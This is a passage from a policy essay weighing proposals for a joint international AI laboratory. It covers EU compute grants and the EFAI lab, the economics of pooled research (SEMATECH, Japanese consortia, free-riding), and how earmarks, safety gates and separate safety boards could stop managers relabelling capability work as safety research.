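The EU has also given computing power directly to one developer. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year. The conditions listed in AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* include compliance with the EU's AI law and public access to the results, but none reserves any of the computing power for safety research.

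The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December. The laboratory will be a non-profit company, owned by a consortium of states, that hires its own researchers and chooses its own projects. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

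The EFAI laboratory's founders value its initial resources at more than €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that €800 million of this is a five-year commitment from private partners, partly in computing time and engineering help. The amount of cash is not public. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the private commitment to the American chip designer AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits.

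The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. This equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. Juijn and colleagues reported that Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024. By You's estimate, €1 billion would cover Anthropic's computing costs for about ten days. Spread over five years, it would be €200 million a year, about a fiftieth of what the CFG wanted to spend annually.

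EFAI's stated aims are models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Libnanews does not list safety research among them, though the laboratory's future directors will set the first programmes. EFAI's political purpose is competitive. At the close of the Paris summit where the seven countries launched it, President Macron said of Europe's position in AI that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

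CERN itself is now working with the French company Mistral on a large AI model for physics, under a European Commission scheme described in The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Companies and foundations in the scheme pledge computing power, data and other help to scientists who want to use AI in their research. The scheme does not pool the development of advanced systems.

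### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

The 2026 LessWrong essay that dismisses a CERN for AI as a distraction considers two versions of the proposal. It describes a new laboratory as politically realistic, but says it would be two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused, and would do little for safety. Pausing and merging those companies would help a great deal, but the essay calls this unlikely because company leaders have too much ego and even Mistral, which is already well behind, would resist being absorbed.

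The author thinks that safety lacks enforcement more than research, and so would start with an international treaty banning the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The author would still support a joint project if a credible offer to pause and merge were made.

EFAI, which Europe has funded, fits the first half of the dilemma fairly well. It is small, late and concerned with competitiveness, and it doesn't ask anyone else to stop. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the developer with the most money does not always win. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well with comparatively few resources, and argue that recent changes in how developers improve their models have created an opening for newcomers. DeepSeek's example shows that a newcomer can get close to the leaders, but not that a public laboratory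 run by several governments could do the same.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warns that a public project could lose the competition for talent and deliver its infrastructure late. It recommends hiring well-known scientists who would attract others, as the British and American safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. Both men are safety researchers, so an institution that followed this advice might become strong in safety even if it never caught up in capability. But the people it hired would have to leave other work, and some of that work would also be on safety.

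Seifert is more hopeful about Europe as a host in *All sounds good except when you look*. He argues that clever people do better work when they are close together, and that Europe scatters or drives away most of its own. In his view, this is a cultural failure that Europeans could correct. That would be easier than correcting a shortage of able people, but gathering clever people in one place would not oblige any developer outside Europe to slow down.

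A laboratory that lags could still do useful safety research. Many methods for looking inside a model can be tried on a weaker one, and outside researchers already work this way. But the laboratory would do little to end the race, since private firms would hardly change their plans for a competitor two generations behind. The critique therefore weakens the claim that a realistic body would reduce race pressure more than it weakens the claim that such a body could add to safety research.

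Brundage argues that a few companies and countries could improve security and safety together even if the rest stayed out, and could add members later. This is reasonable for safety research, which can grow in small steps. It works less well for slowing AI development, because each early member gives up some of its lead while the companies outside keep theirs.

MacAskill replies that he doesn't expect governments to accept his treaty today, but thinks some event could suddenly change political opinion and that it would be useful to have a detailed plan ready. The events of 2026 only partly support this, since the companies responded with pauses and a voluntary accord but remained separate. A worse incident might prompt a stronger response, though governments in a hurry might choose a national project or a simple ban instead of his treaty.

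### What the heads of AI companies have said

Leaders of AI companies have expressed support for joint development for years. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. As another option, they suggested an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities could grow each year.

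Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been the most consistent supporter of the CERN model. He once said the world would eventually need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. At Davos in January 2026, he went further, describing an international effort in which the best scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. He also said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Such a pause would require a common rule or an exclusive body, and he didn't claim either was close.

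More recent statements by company leaders have mostly been about oversight. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman and Hassabis both called for a body like the IAEA, and Amodei called for enforced limits. In June, OpenAI also asked for an international oversight organisation. An inspectorate could require every company to meet certain conditions before proceeding, but each company would still decide what share of its resources to spend on safety research.

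A company gives up little by supporting a merger that depends on everyone else agreeing. None of these statements commits anyone to hand over computing power or staff, not even the 1 per cent that Brundage's plan might start with.

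## What pooling saves and where the savings go

Premise 3 is that pooling frees resources because competitors now pay separately for the same work. They certainly duplicate some work, but it is less clear how much a merged body could drop without losing anything useful, or what its members would do with the savings.

### What rivals repeat

The most visible duplication is in developing the model itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year. Each company pays this for a model that does much the same things as its rivals' models. Once a model exists, serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer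 can serve more cheaply than several. If five companies each spend $1 billion developing a model and serve 100 million people each, development costs $10 per person. A single company serving all 500 million would spend $2 per person.

The final training run may be a small part of the work that AI companies duplicate. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the computing power used to develop Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Debugging took 3.9 per cent, about as much as training the final model, while failed experiments and periodic evaluation during training took 10 per cent each. These figures come from one fairly small model and may not hold elsewhere, but if larger developers resemble Kyutai, most of the work they duplicate is trial and error that outsiders never see.

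Competitors rarely tell each other which experiments failed, so each has to find the dead ends for itself. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) measures something similar in 24,008 runs by AI agents. Runs that re-derived other agents' solutions used 14.4 per cent of the tokens (the units of text that models process), and runs that produced no measurable improvement used another 44.8 per cent. A failed run is useful the first time because it rules something out, and is wasteful only when another agent repeats it because the failure wasn't recorded.

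The agents were working through a common set of 228 tasks, which companies are not, so the 14.4 per cent cannot be used to estimate duplication between companies. The point about records does apply to companies, and it suggests an easier remedy than a merger, since they could publish their failures. They have little reason to do so while a rival would benefit from the time saved.

There appears to be no published estimate of how much AI companies spend on repeating each other's research. To make one, somebody would have to compare several companies' confidential lists of experiments and judge which experiments were really the same.

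### Attempts that only look like duplicates

That judgement is difficult because two teams with the same goal may be trying different things, and a budget doesn't show whether they are. If five teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a research problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent. A manager who closed four of them as duplicates would save 80 per cent of the cost but reduce the chance of a solution to 30 per cent. If all five were trying the same method, and the method either works or doesn't, closing four would barely reduce that chance.

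*AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one simulated laboratory, run by AI agents, with three working in parallel. The three improved faster and reached a best accuracy of 79.8 per cent, against 78.2 per cent for the one, but they cost about $280 in total, roughly three times as much. A company in a close race might pay that for the gains in accuracy and speed, but a body without rivals would have less use for the speed. Some parallel work is therefore worth its cost only because of the race, and a single body could drop it even though it doesn't strictly duplicate other work.

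### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that five developers each spend 100 units of money a year, 95 on capability research and 5 on safety research. Suppose also that a merged body could cut 30 per cent of the capability spending without losing any results, because that work is duplicated. The five spend 475 units a year on capability research, so a merger would free 142.5 units. The body could use this money in three ways.

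| | Total budget | Safety spending | Safety share (of money) | Distinct capability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 500 | 25 | 5% | 332.5 |
| Savings go to safety | 500 | 167.5 | 33.5% | 332.5 |
| Savings go to speed | 500 | 25 | 5% | 475 |
| Savings go back to members | 357.5 | 25 | 7% | 332.5 |

If all the savings go to safety, the body just meets the one-third target that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed, without giving up any capability research. If the savings go back to the members, the safety share rises by two-fifths, and the body could truthfully announce that increase even though nobody has spent more on safety.

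If the savings go to faster development, the safety share doesn't change, but the body spends less on safety before each new capability arrives. It does 43 per cent more distinct capability work. Gan assumes that progress grows with the square root of computing power. If the same is true of spending, development is about 20 per cent faster. A capability that was two years away arrives in 20 months, by which time the body has spent about 42 units on safety instead of 50. Which outcome follows depends on who controls the budget, not on how much the merger saves.

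The savings could be much smaller. If half of the apparent duplication consists of useful parallel attempts, the merger frees only 71.25 units. If running a joint organisation costs an extra 50 units a year, 21.25 are left, and the safety share can rise to at most about 9 per cent.

### What SEMATECH's members did with their savings

The closest real evidence comes from research consortia, in which competing companies jointly pay for some of their research. In 1987, fourteen American semiconductor companies that were losing ground to Japan founded one called SEMATECH. The US Department of Defense paid just under half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff, for six to 30 months. SEMATECH worked on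 manufacturing methods and equipment, and did not design or sell chips. Members remained free to do any other research.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two reasons companies might join such a consortium. Under the *commitment* hypothesis, they join so that all of them must fund research that also benefits competitors, which each company would otherwise leave to the others. Their total research spending should then rise, by up to 1 per cent of sales. Under the *sharing* hypothesis, they join to avoid paying separately for the same research, so their total spending should fall.

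They describe a member's *effective research* as

effective research = own research + *θ* × SEMATECH's research

where *θ* is the value of a dollar of SEMATECH's research to the member, compared with a dollar of its own. If 14 equal members each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government doubles the money, SEMATECH's research equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. A member that wants as much effective research as before can therefore cut its own by 28*θ* per cent of sales. After it has paid its dues, its total research spending is lower by 28*θ* − 1 per cent of sales.

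Before SEMATECH, members spent about 10 per cent of sales on research. If each dollar of pooled research had replaced more than 36 cents of a member's own (*θ* > 0.36), members could have stopped doing their own research, but they continued most of it. Irwin and Klenow infer that *θ* was substantially lower. On these assumptions, either the companies' work differed or SEMATECH's was less useful to them.

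To estimate the savings, Irwin and Klenow compared six members with other semiconductor companies in a sample of 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. They allowed for lasting differences between companies and for changes across the industry. Members' research spending as a share of sales was about 1.4 percentage points lower than it otherwise would have been, even with their dues included. The savings came to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending, and Irwin and Klenow took the result as support for the sharing hypothesis.

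The figure is shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis on the original data and found that one published estimate, a cut of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01. A version that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a cut of about 1.5 points. When they added 46 companies and five more years of data, the results became less precise and varied with the method. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

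They also object that sharing need not reduce spending at all. Suppose two companies must each spend 60 on groundwork before starting a product that costs another 30 and will earn 80. Neither will begin, because each would lose 10. If they split the groundwork, each spends 30 on it and 30 on its product, so both go ahead and total research spending rises from nothing to 120. By paying for shared infrastructure and basic methods, a non-exclusive AI body could likewise make capability projects affordable that no member would have started alone.

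SEMATECH supports a weak form of premise 3, since pooling probably did save money, though much less than a complete overlap would have allowed. The evidence is less favorable to premise 4. Members did not have to spend the savings on any particular purpose, and Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose relative to other companies', as the sharing hypothesis predicts, though they warn that this estimate is much less precise. This outcome is closest to the last row of the table, in which the members take their money back.

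SEMATECH spent about 80 per cent of its research money on projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Any member could leave after two years' notice, and three did in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was now giving grants to equipment makers instead of developing better ways to make chips. A safety programme that needed ten years to show results would be in a weak position in a body whose members could leave that easily.

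### When joint research adds to members' own

Japanese consortia seem to have had the opposite effect on spending. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) found that companies that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research as a result, and also got more from it. Their later study of about 145 consortia, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, measured success by counting members' patents in the fields each consortium targeted. Its strictest comparison put the gain at around 5 per cent.

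The consortia did best when members worked on similar technologies and the research was basic. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when members sold competing products. AI developers have similar technology, and some safety research, such as interpretability, is fairly basic. But they also compete for the same customers, so a body that left them as rivals would keep a condition that seems to hurt joint research. A full merger would end competition between the companies, but not between the countries that owned the body.

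Members' patents levelled off as a typical consortium was ending, then rose sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies were holding back discoveries, because many consortia kept the patents on whatever members found during the joint work. Scientists on loan to an AI body from national laboratories might also hold back their best ideas.

### Letting others pay

A joint budget is also vulnerable to free-riding, in which a member enjoys the results and leaves others to pay for them. Suppose ten countries share a body, and each $1 of its safety research produces $3 of benefits, spread evenly among them. A country that contributes $1 gets back 30 cents, so it would rather contribute nothing. If all ten commit to $1 each, each gets back $3. Flamm and Wang explain that in economists' models, a joint venture with voluntary contributions usually produces the least effective research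 of any arrangement considered, and one with agreed contributions produces the most.

SEMATECH dealt with free-riding partly by setting minimum dues and partly by keeping benefits from outsiders. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year. An AI body could withhold its capability findings in the same way. Withholding safety findings would make less sense, because an outsider's unsafe system endangers the members too. Safety research is therefore the part of the budget where free-riding is hardest to prevent.

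Minimum dues also don't stop a member from cutting what it spends at home. A finance ministry that pays for the body's safety research may well ask why it still needs a national AI safety institute. Closing the institute does no harm if it was repeating work needlessly, but safety tests are often repeated on purpose, because a second team may find a flaw that the first missed. If two independent teams each have a 70 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it. A government that closed one team would save money but raise the chance of missing the flaw from 9 to 30 per cent.

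### Merged computing power and speed

Pooling could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, because a merged body can use all its members' chips on one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western developers merged. Their combined computing power would speed them up, but bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might slow them down. China might respond by speeding up its own work, merging its own developers, or trying to obstruct the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

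A longer lead could still let the project pause later, as MacAskill hopes his larger training runs would. However, Forethought points out that governments that had merged their developers to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. A merger would also end some safety work that developers do only because they compete, such as examining rivals' systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible than those rivals.

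Forethought considers the overall effect of a merger "very unclear", but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. That judgement concerns a Western project competing with China. If China belonged to the international body, China would have less reason to race against it, but the body would combine even more computing power.

Like the three companies in Gan's model, a merged body would have to cut the share of its resources spent on capability research just to avoid speeding up. If five equal developers merged without cutting this share, they would advance about 2.2 times as fast as one does alone. To cancel that speedup, they would have to cut the share to a fifth of its old level. In the invented example, capability spending would fall from 475 units to 95, freeing 380. The true number freed would be lower, because each developer's present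 pace depends partly on ideas from the others. Ending duplication would free only 142.5 of the 380 units. To free the rest, the members would have to give up capability research that nobody else was doing.

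## Who controls the body's budget and what could bind it

Premise 4 is that the people who run the body would spend the freed resources on safety and preparedness research. They would have other uses for the money and chips, so members who wanted it spent on this research would need rules requiring it.

Suppose a body has 1,000 units of computing power. It uses 600 for capability research, 100 for safety research and 300 to serve members and customers. The members then adopt an earmark, a floor that reserves 30 per cent of the computing power for safety research. The managers could report that they had met it in any of these ways:

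| | Serving users | Capability research | Safety research | Reported safety share | True safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floor | 300 | 600 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Move chips from capability research | 300 | 400 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| Move chips from users | 100 | 600 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| Relabel | 300 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 10% |

*Relabelling* means recording capability research as safety research. In the last row, the managers relabel 200 units of capability research that have some connection with safety, without reallocating any chips. Much work advances both safety and capability, so they would have plenty to choose from and might sincerely believe the new labels. For example, an AI research assistant that can work on alignment can also help design the next model.

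How hard they would be pushed towards the last row depends on what the people with influence over the budget want.

### Member governments, and countries without a vote

Governments that fund the body will expect something in return. In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, each member receives profits in proportion to its investment. A finance ministry that invested $50 billion and expected a 10 per cent annual return would count a year's delay as a $5 billion loss, but its accounts would not show any accident that the delay prevented.

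Members will also want contracts at home. MacAskill would put half of the data centres in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. A host country gets the construction work and the power stations whatever the chips are used for, so it would probably prefer a floor for computing power to one for researchers' salaries. But a computing floor would do little for preparedness research, which would need its own earmarked funds.

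Defence ministries have a third interest. An AI system that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a ministry that wanted it for break-ins could describe the whole programme as cyber preparedness.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the inducements that researchers have suggested for joining an agreement, including pooled research and access to AI technology for countries that lag behind. Leading countries could gain a larger share of the world market by sharing the technology. These inducements might well persuade governments to join, but they would join expecting capable AI soon.

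Countries outside the body would share the danger but have no control over it. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, and only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. Suppose a faster schedule is worth 100 to the members and 5 to everyone else, while the expected harm from the extra risk is 60 to the members and 500 to everyone else. The members would gain 40 by speeding up, but the world as a whole would lose 455.

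### Managers, contractors and staff

The body's managers need results to show the members who renew their budget. A new model is easy to demonstrate, but a year spent finding out that a safety method doesn't work is hard to present as an achievement, even if it prevents a disaster. Managers may also want a larger organisation, and more capable AI is the easiest way to justify one. They could satisfy the floor and keep their research schedule by relabelling 200 units.

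MacAskill's plan relies on hired companies, whose aims would depend on the contract. If the contract paid for each new capability, a three-month safety test would delay the company's income by three months. If it paid the company's costs plus a fee, the company would gain from a long project and might welcome safety research whether or not it was useful. The members could also vote to let a company sell what it had developed, and a contractor hoping for such a vote would want a product early. Two contractors competing for the next contract would bring some race pressure back inside the body. Forethought warns that teams within a single project might also race each other.

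A contractor would also run the chips, so it would probably be the one to label the jobs.

Technical staff are the most likely to notice a danger first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that any staff member of a single project run by the US government should be able to halt a training run for a short time, with increasingly senior approval needed to extend the halt. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Staff could also lodge a formal objection anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve it.

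She expects that without such protections, the project's incentives would favour people with less cautious views of the risk. A single body could make this worse because it would be the only employer for work on the most advanced systems. A safety researcher who loses an argument at a company today can join a competitor. Staff who cannot credibly threaten to leave have less influence over the budget.

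### Reasons to hurry without a rival

Members may have good reasons to want AI's benefits quickly. Suppose new medicines would save 100,000 lives a month, so a year's delay would mean 1.2 million more deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average. The calculation strongly favours waiting, but members could easily decide against it because patients and their families can campaign for the medicines, while nobody knows who the 80 million are.

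Prestige probably also favours capabilities over safety research. A head of government can more easily take credit for a new model or data centre than for preventing a catastrophe.

Members may also hurry because they fear each other. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, so the other founders might worry that it would seize the data centres once AGI existed. To guard against this, MacAskill's plan would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that shut the data centres down. The body would also encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

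If members doubted these safeguards, they would have reason to collect the benefits before the partnership broke up. They might also want the body to stay far ahead of anything a departing member could build alone. The 200 relabelled units would then look like insurance, and even a member that had voted for the floor might not object.

People who want faster development also have a reason to exaggerate such fears. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the officials who estimate foreign progress strictly separate from the teams that build AI. An international body would need the same separation when estimating what its members might be doing in secret.

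### A monopoly with nobody watching

Forethought points out that a single project, with no competitors to examine its systems, leaves fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to reveal malpractice. It also leaves no other developers to compare its safety spending against. If five developers report spending 25 per cent of their budgets on safety and a sixth reports 10, the sixth can be asked to explain the gap, but nobody can say whether a lone developer's 10 per cent is high or low.

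The members could write transparency and outside scrutiny into the body's rules. Forethought replies that the people in charge could more easily reverse such rules because they would be policy choices, not requirements for surviving competition. A company that stops caring what customers think may lose them to a competitor, but an exclusive body could stop publishing its test results without that risk because it would have the only product.

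Some market pressure could survive if the body sold access to companies that competed with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supplier whose customers bear some of the cost when its AI is unsafe. Even without a rival, the supplier invests in safety because customers will pay more for safer AI, and competition among them generally leads it to invest more. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the body's customers, like those of competing AI developers, would pay mainly for everyday reliability. They would therefore fund much the same projects that the managers might want to relabel.

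### Why members might insist on caution

The body's members would bear the consequences of an accident, and they could slow down without losing customers to one another. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a single set of stopping points for all the work as a key advantage of a central project, because the least careful company could not get ahead by ignoring them.

Distrust among members could also help. MacAskill expects them to demand checks and balances because each will fear losing power to the others. Most of those checks would aim to prevent a takeover by one country, but some would also let a worried minority stop dangerous work. Suppose any one of the nine founders could use the shutdown switch alone, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of deciding that the work is too dangerous. The chance that at least one of them stops it that year is then 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 per cent.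 If at least five had to agree, the chance would be about 1 in 30,000.

Real governments would share their assessments, so a majority would form more often than in this example. A single member could also abuse its switch, for instance by threatening to use it during a dispute over profits. Even so, the example suggests that the rule for stopping could matter more than how cautious the typical member is.

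Distrust between members would protect the 30 per cent floor only if they disagreed about how fast development should go. A country that gained little from faster development might send its own experts to check the labels on jobs running elsewhere. If every member gained from the 200 relabelled units, each might leave the labels unchecked even if it distrusted the others. Shared danger gives members a reason to be careful, but they also share the profits, and the structure of a single body does not ensure that they will choose caution. Premise 4 is justified only if the rules hold even when most members would rather break them.

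### Earmarks, and the European Union's climate floor

To earmark resources for safety research, the members define what counts as safety research, set its share, record how the body uses its resources, and compare the record with the share. A floor set as a percentage of current computing power would grow with the total, unlike OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of the chips it had secured by 2023. The Human Genome Project offers a precedent for earmarks, since it reserved part of its budget for the ethical and social questions its research raised. The definition is the weak step, because whoever decides what counts as safety research can meet the floor by changing the definition alone.

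The European Union set a floor of this kind when it committed to spending at least 20 per cent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. The European Commission, which manages the budget, later reported spending 20.1 per cent, or €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the Commission had overstated the figure by at least €72 billion and that the true share was around 13 per cent.

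Most of the gap came from how the Commission counted. It counted 100, 40 or 0 per cent of each type of spending, depending on how much it expected the spending to contribute to climate action. For example, farmers who receive EU payments have to follow certain rules on soil and land. The Commission treated a fifth of one large category of these payments as contributing moderately and counted 40 per cent of that fifth, which added €17.5 billion to the total. The auditors judged the real contribution negligible, partly because farmers who broke the rules often got only a warning. Over 80 per cent of the overstatement came from agriculture, where greenhouse gas emissions had not fallen since 2010.

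The officials had a method and applied it generously, so nobody had to forge anything. The same method would make the body's floor very easy to meet. If the managers classed 500 of their 600 units of capability research as making a moderate contribution to safety, 40 per cent of those 500 units would count, which would supply the missing 200.

Outright relabelling on the European scale would do less damage than this. Auditors found that a third of the reported climate spending should not have been counted. If the same were true of the body's reported 300 units, 200 would remain, twice what the body spent on safety before. A floor can therefore be better than none even if some of the spending is mislabelled. The members could set the floor at 45 per cent in the hope of getting 30, but a higher floor would also give the managers more reason to relabel.

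For its fund to help countries recover from the pandemic, the EU raised the floor to 37 per cent. Each country proposed the categories for its own projects, and the Commission checked them. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) reports that the Commission judged the floor met at the planning stage, with 42.5 per cent, or €275 billion out of €648 billion. That figure rested on estimated costs, and the auditors found the reporting "disconnected from actual costs and results". They estimated that the figure could be overstated by at least €34.5 billion (Eunews, 2024). Subtracting that leaves 37.1 per cent, so a slightly larger error would put the fund below its floor.

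Countries also relabel spending to meet minimums they have promised one another. In June 2025 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence by 2035. Core defence must make up 3.5 per cent, while the other 1.5 per cent can include items such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. Italy considered counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily towards the 1.5 per cent, according to Defense News' *In Italy, a bridge to Sicily may offer piece to NATO spending* (2025). It had dropped the idea by September, according to Defense News' *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending* (2025). Earlier that year the government had announced that it would meet the previous target of 2 per cent by including military pensions and the coast guard. MNI's *Italy eyes transition to new NATO target* notes that countries do not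 usually count these.

Brookings' *Europe's difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending* suggests that governments with weak finances are the most tempted to present spending they had already planned as military. An AI body would face the same temptation when chips were scarce. It would also find relabelling easier to hide than Italy did, because anyone can recognise a bridge, but only a specialist with access to the code can tell what a training job is for.

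Outsiders could still look for signs that a reported shift to safety research was not real. In the example, the accounts show safety research tripling and capability research falling from 600 units to 400, but no team moves and no new project starts. If progress depends on the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a real cut of that size should slow it by about 18 per cent. A body that reported the cut but kept improving its models at the old pace would need to explain how. Better methods could be the reason, so the unchanged pace would justify an inspection but would not prove misreporting.

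The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish everything they run on their safety chips. This would be a weaker deterrent for a single international body. An exclusive body would have no competitors to profit from what it published, and a non-exclusive one could refuse to publish, arguing that an outside rival would read the results.

### A gate before each larger training run

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a gate that would work as follows:

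1. Before a training run, the technical team writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system will be acceptably safe.
2. A separate risk team estimates the chance of catastrophe if the project goes ahead.
3. A board of technical experts votes, and the work proceeds only with a supermajority.
4. The team returns to the board after the main training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to new systems or data.

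If the board did its job, relabelling would no longer help the managers. Suppose a convincing safety case takes 300 units of real safety research running for a year. A body that had moved all 300 units to safety research would pass the gate after one year. A body that had only relabelled 200 of them would have 100 units doing real safety research and would need three years, so managers who wanted speed would have reason to fund safety research. They would probably choose whatever research persuaded the board soonest, which might not be the most important kind.

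Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a strict gate would probably force the project to pause. The managers could then give all the idle chips to customers, as under Gan's common rule. A body that wanted both time for safety research and spending on it would therefore also need an earmark.

The spacing of the gates matters too. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that companies' own policies called for new tests at different intervals. OpenAI's policy required them after every twofold increase in effective computing power (which also counts improvements in method), Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, these policies would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

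Managers could try to get around a gate by splitting one large run into several smaller ones or, as with budgets, by relabelling it as an experiment on the safety of large models and asking for an exemption. The members could defeat the gate more directly by replacing board members or lowering the standard. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when tests are inconclusive, a project may accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken. Signs that the gate was failing would include a board that had never refused a run, several runs just below the threshold, and a standard that changed shortly before a run that would have failed it.

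The voting rule determines which side must persuade the other. If a run needs two-thirds of the votes to go ahead, a little over a third can stop it, but if stopping a run needs two-thirds, a little over a third can keep it going even when most members are worried.

### A safety organisation with its own money

The members could also take safety research out of the control of the developer's managers by paying separate dues to a safety organisation with its own director, board and chips. In the example, this organisation would control 300 units, which capability researchers could not use even if they called their work safety research. The arrangement would also avoid making one agency responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe, a dual role the US Atomic Energy Commission had for nuclear power.

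The organisation would depend on the developer for access to the newest models. By delaying access for six months, the developer could make 300 units of computing power much less useful without cutting the organisation's budget. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, is one partial precedent. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the energy department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. She would give an AI board binding power, but limit that power as far as possible to technical safety so that the board did not become a rival government.

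Staff who assess risks might communicate less with those who manage them if the two groups are separated, even when everybody cooperates. For this reason, a 1983 report by the American National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between the two tasks but not separate staffs. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff anyway, because fear of foreign rivals could distort the assessments, and would have the teams meet every week.

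Members could undermine a separate safety organisation by paying it less in dues. If the developer claimed to be doing 200 units of safety research already, a finance ministry could argue that the safety organisation needed only 100. Members, rather than the developer, would then be counting relabelled work towards the 30 per cent. Warning signs would include late access to models, unfilled posts and cuts to the safety budget justified by work done elsewhere.

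The safety board could also include countries that share the risk but have no vote on the main board. These countries would receive little of the profit, so they would have less reason to favour speed. The largest investors might refuse, though they would give up less by offering seats on a safety board than by sharing control of the developer.

### A levy on pooled capability work

A levy makes capability research pay for safety research. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, designs one for competing companies that want to share chips, data or technical findings. ("Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others.) The scheme runs in these steps:

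1. A matchmaker finds two companies with complementary resources and arranges the deal.
2. It charges them a fee equal to the expected harm from the speedup that the deal causes.
3. It spends the fee on alignment research, which makes safety knowledge advance faster.
4. Once safety knowledge has advanced far enough, companies no longer find themselves racing when the race is a bad bet for them.

Companies join if the fee is lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Once they have met, they could avoid the fee by dealing directly, so the matchmaker excludes any company it catches doing this. Suppose each company gains 10 from a deal before paying a fee of 2. A company that cheats saves 2 once but loses 8 on every later deal. By Kapelko's formula, cheating is profitable only if the company values each later round at less than a fifth of the one before.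 That seems unlikely in an ordinary market, but it could happen near the end of a race, when a company expects few further rounds.

A single body could adapt the scheme by charging each capability project in computing power, which would go to safety research. At a rate of 0.75 units per unit of capability research, 400 units of capability research would support 300 of safety research. If capability research doubled, safety research would too. But managers would have an incentive to relabel capability projects as safety research, since relabelling a 200-unit project would avoid a charge of 150 units.

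Kapelko's most useful result concerns *leakage*, the fraction of the safety fund that ends up advancing capability. In a simplified form, the fund keeps safety ahead only if

*F* × [*a*(1 − *ρ*) − *bρ*] > *c*

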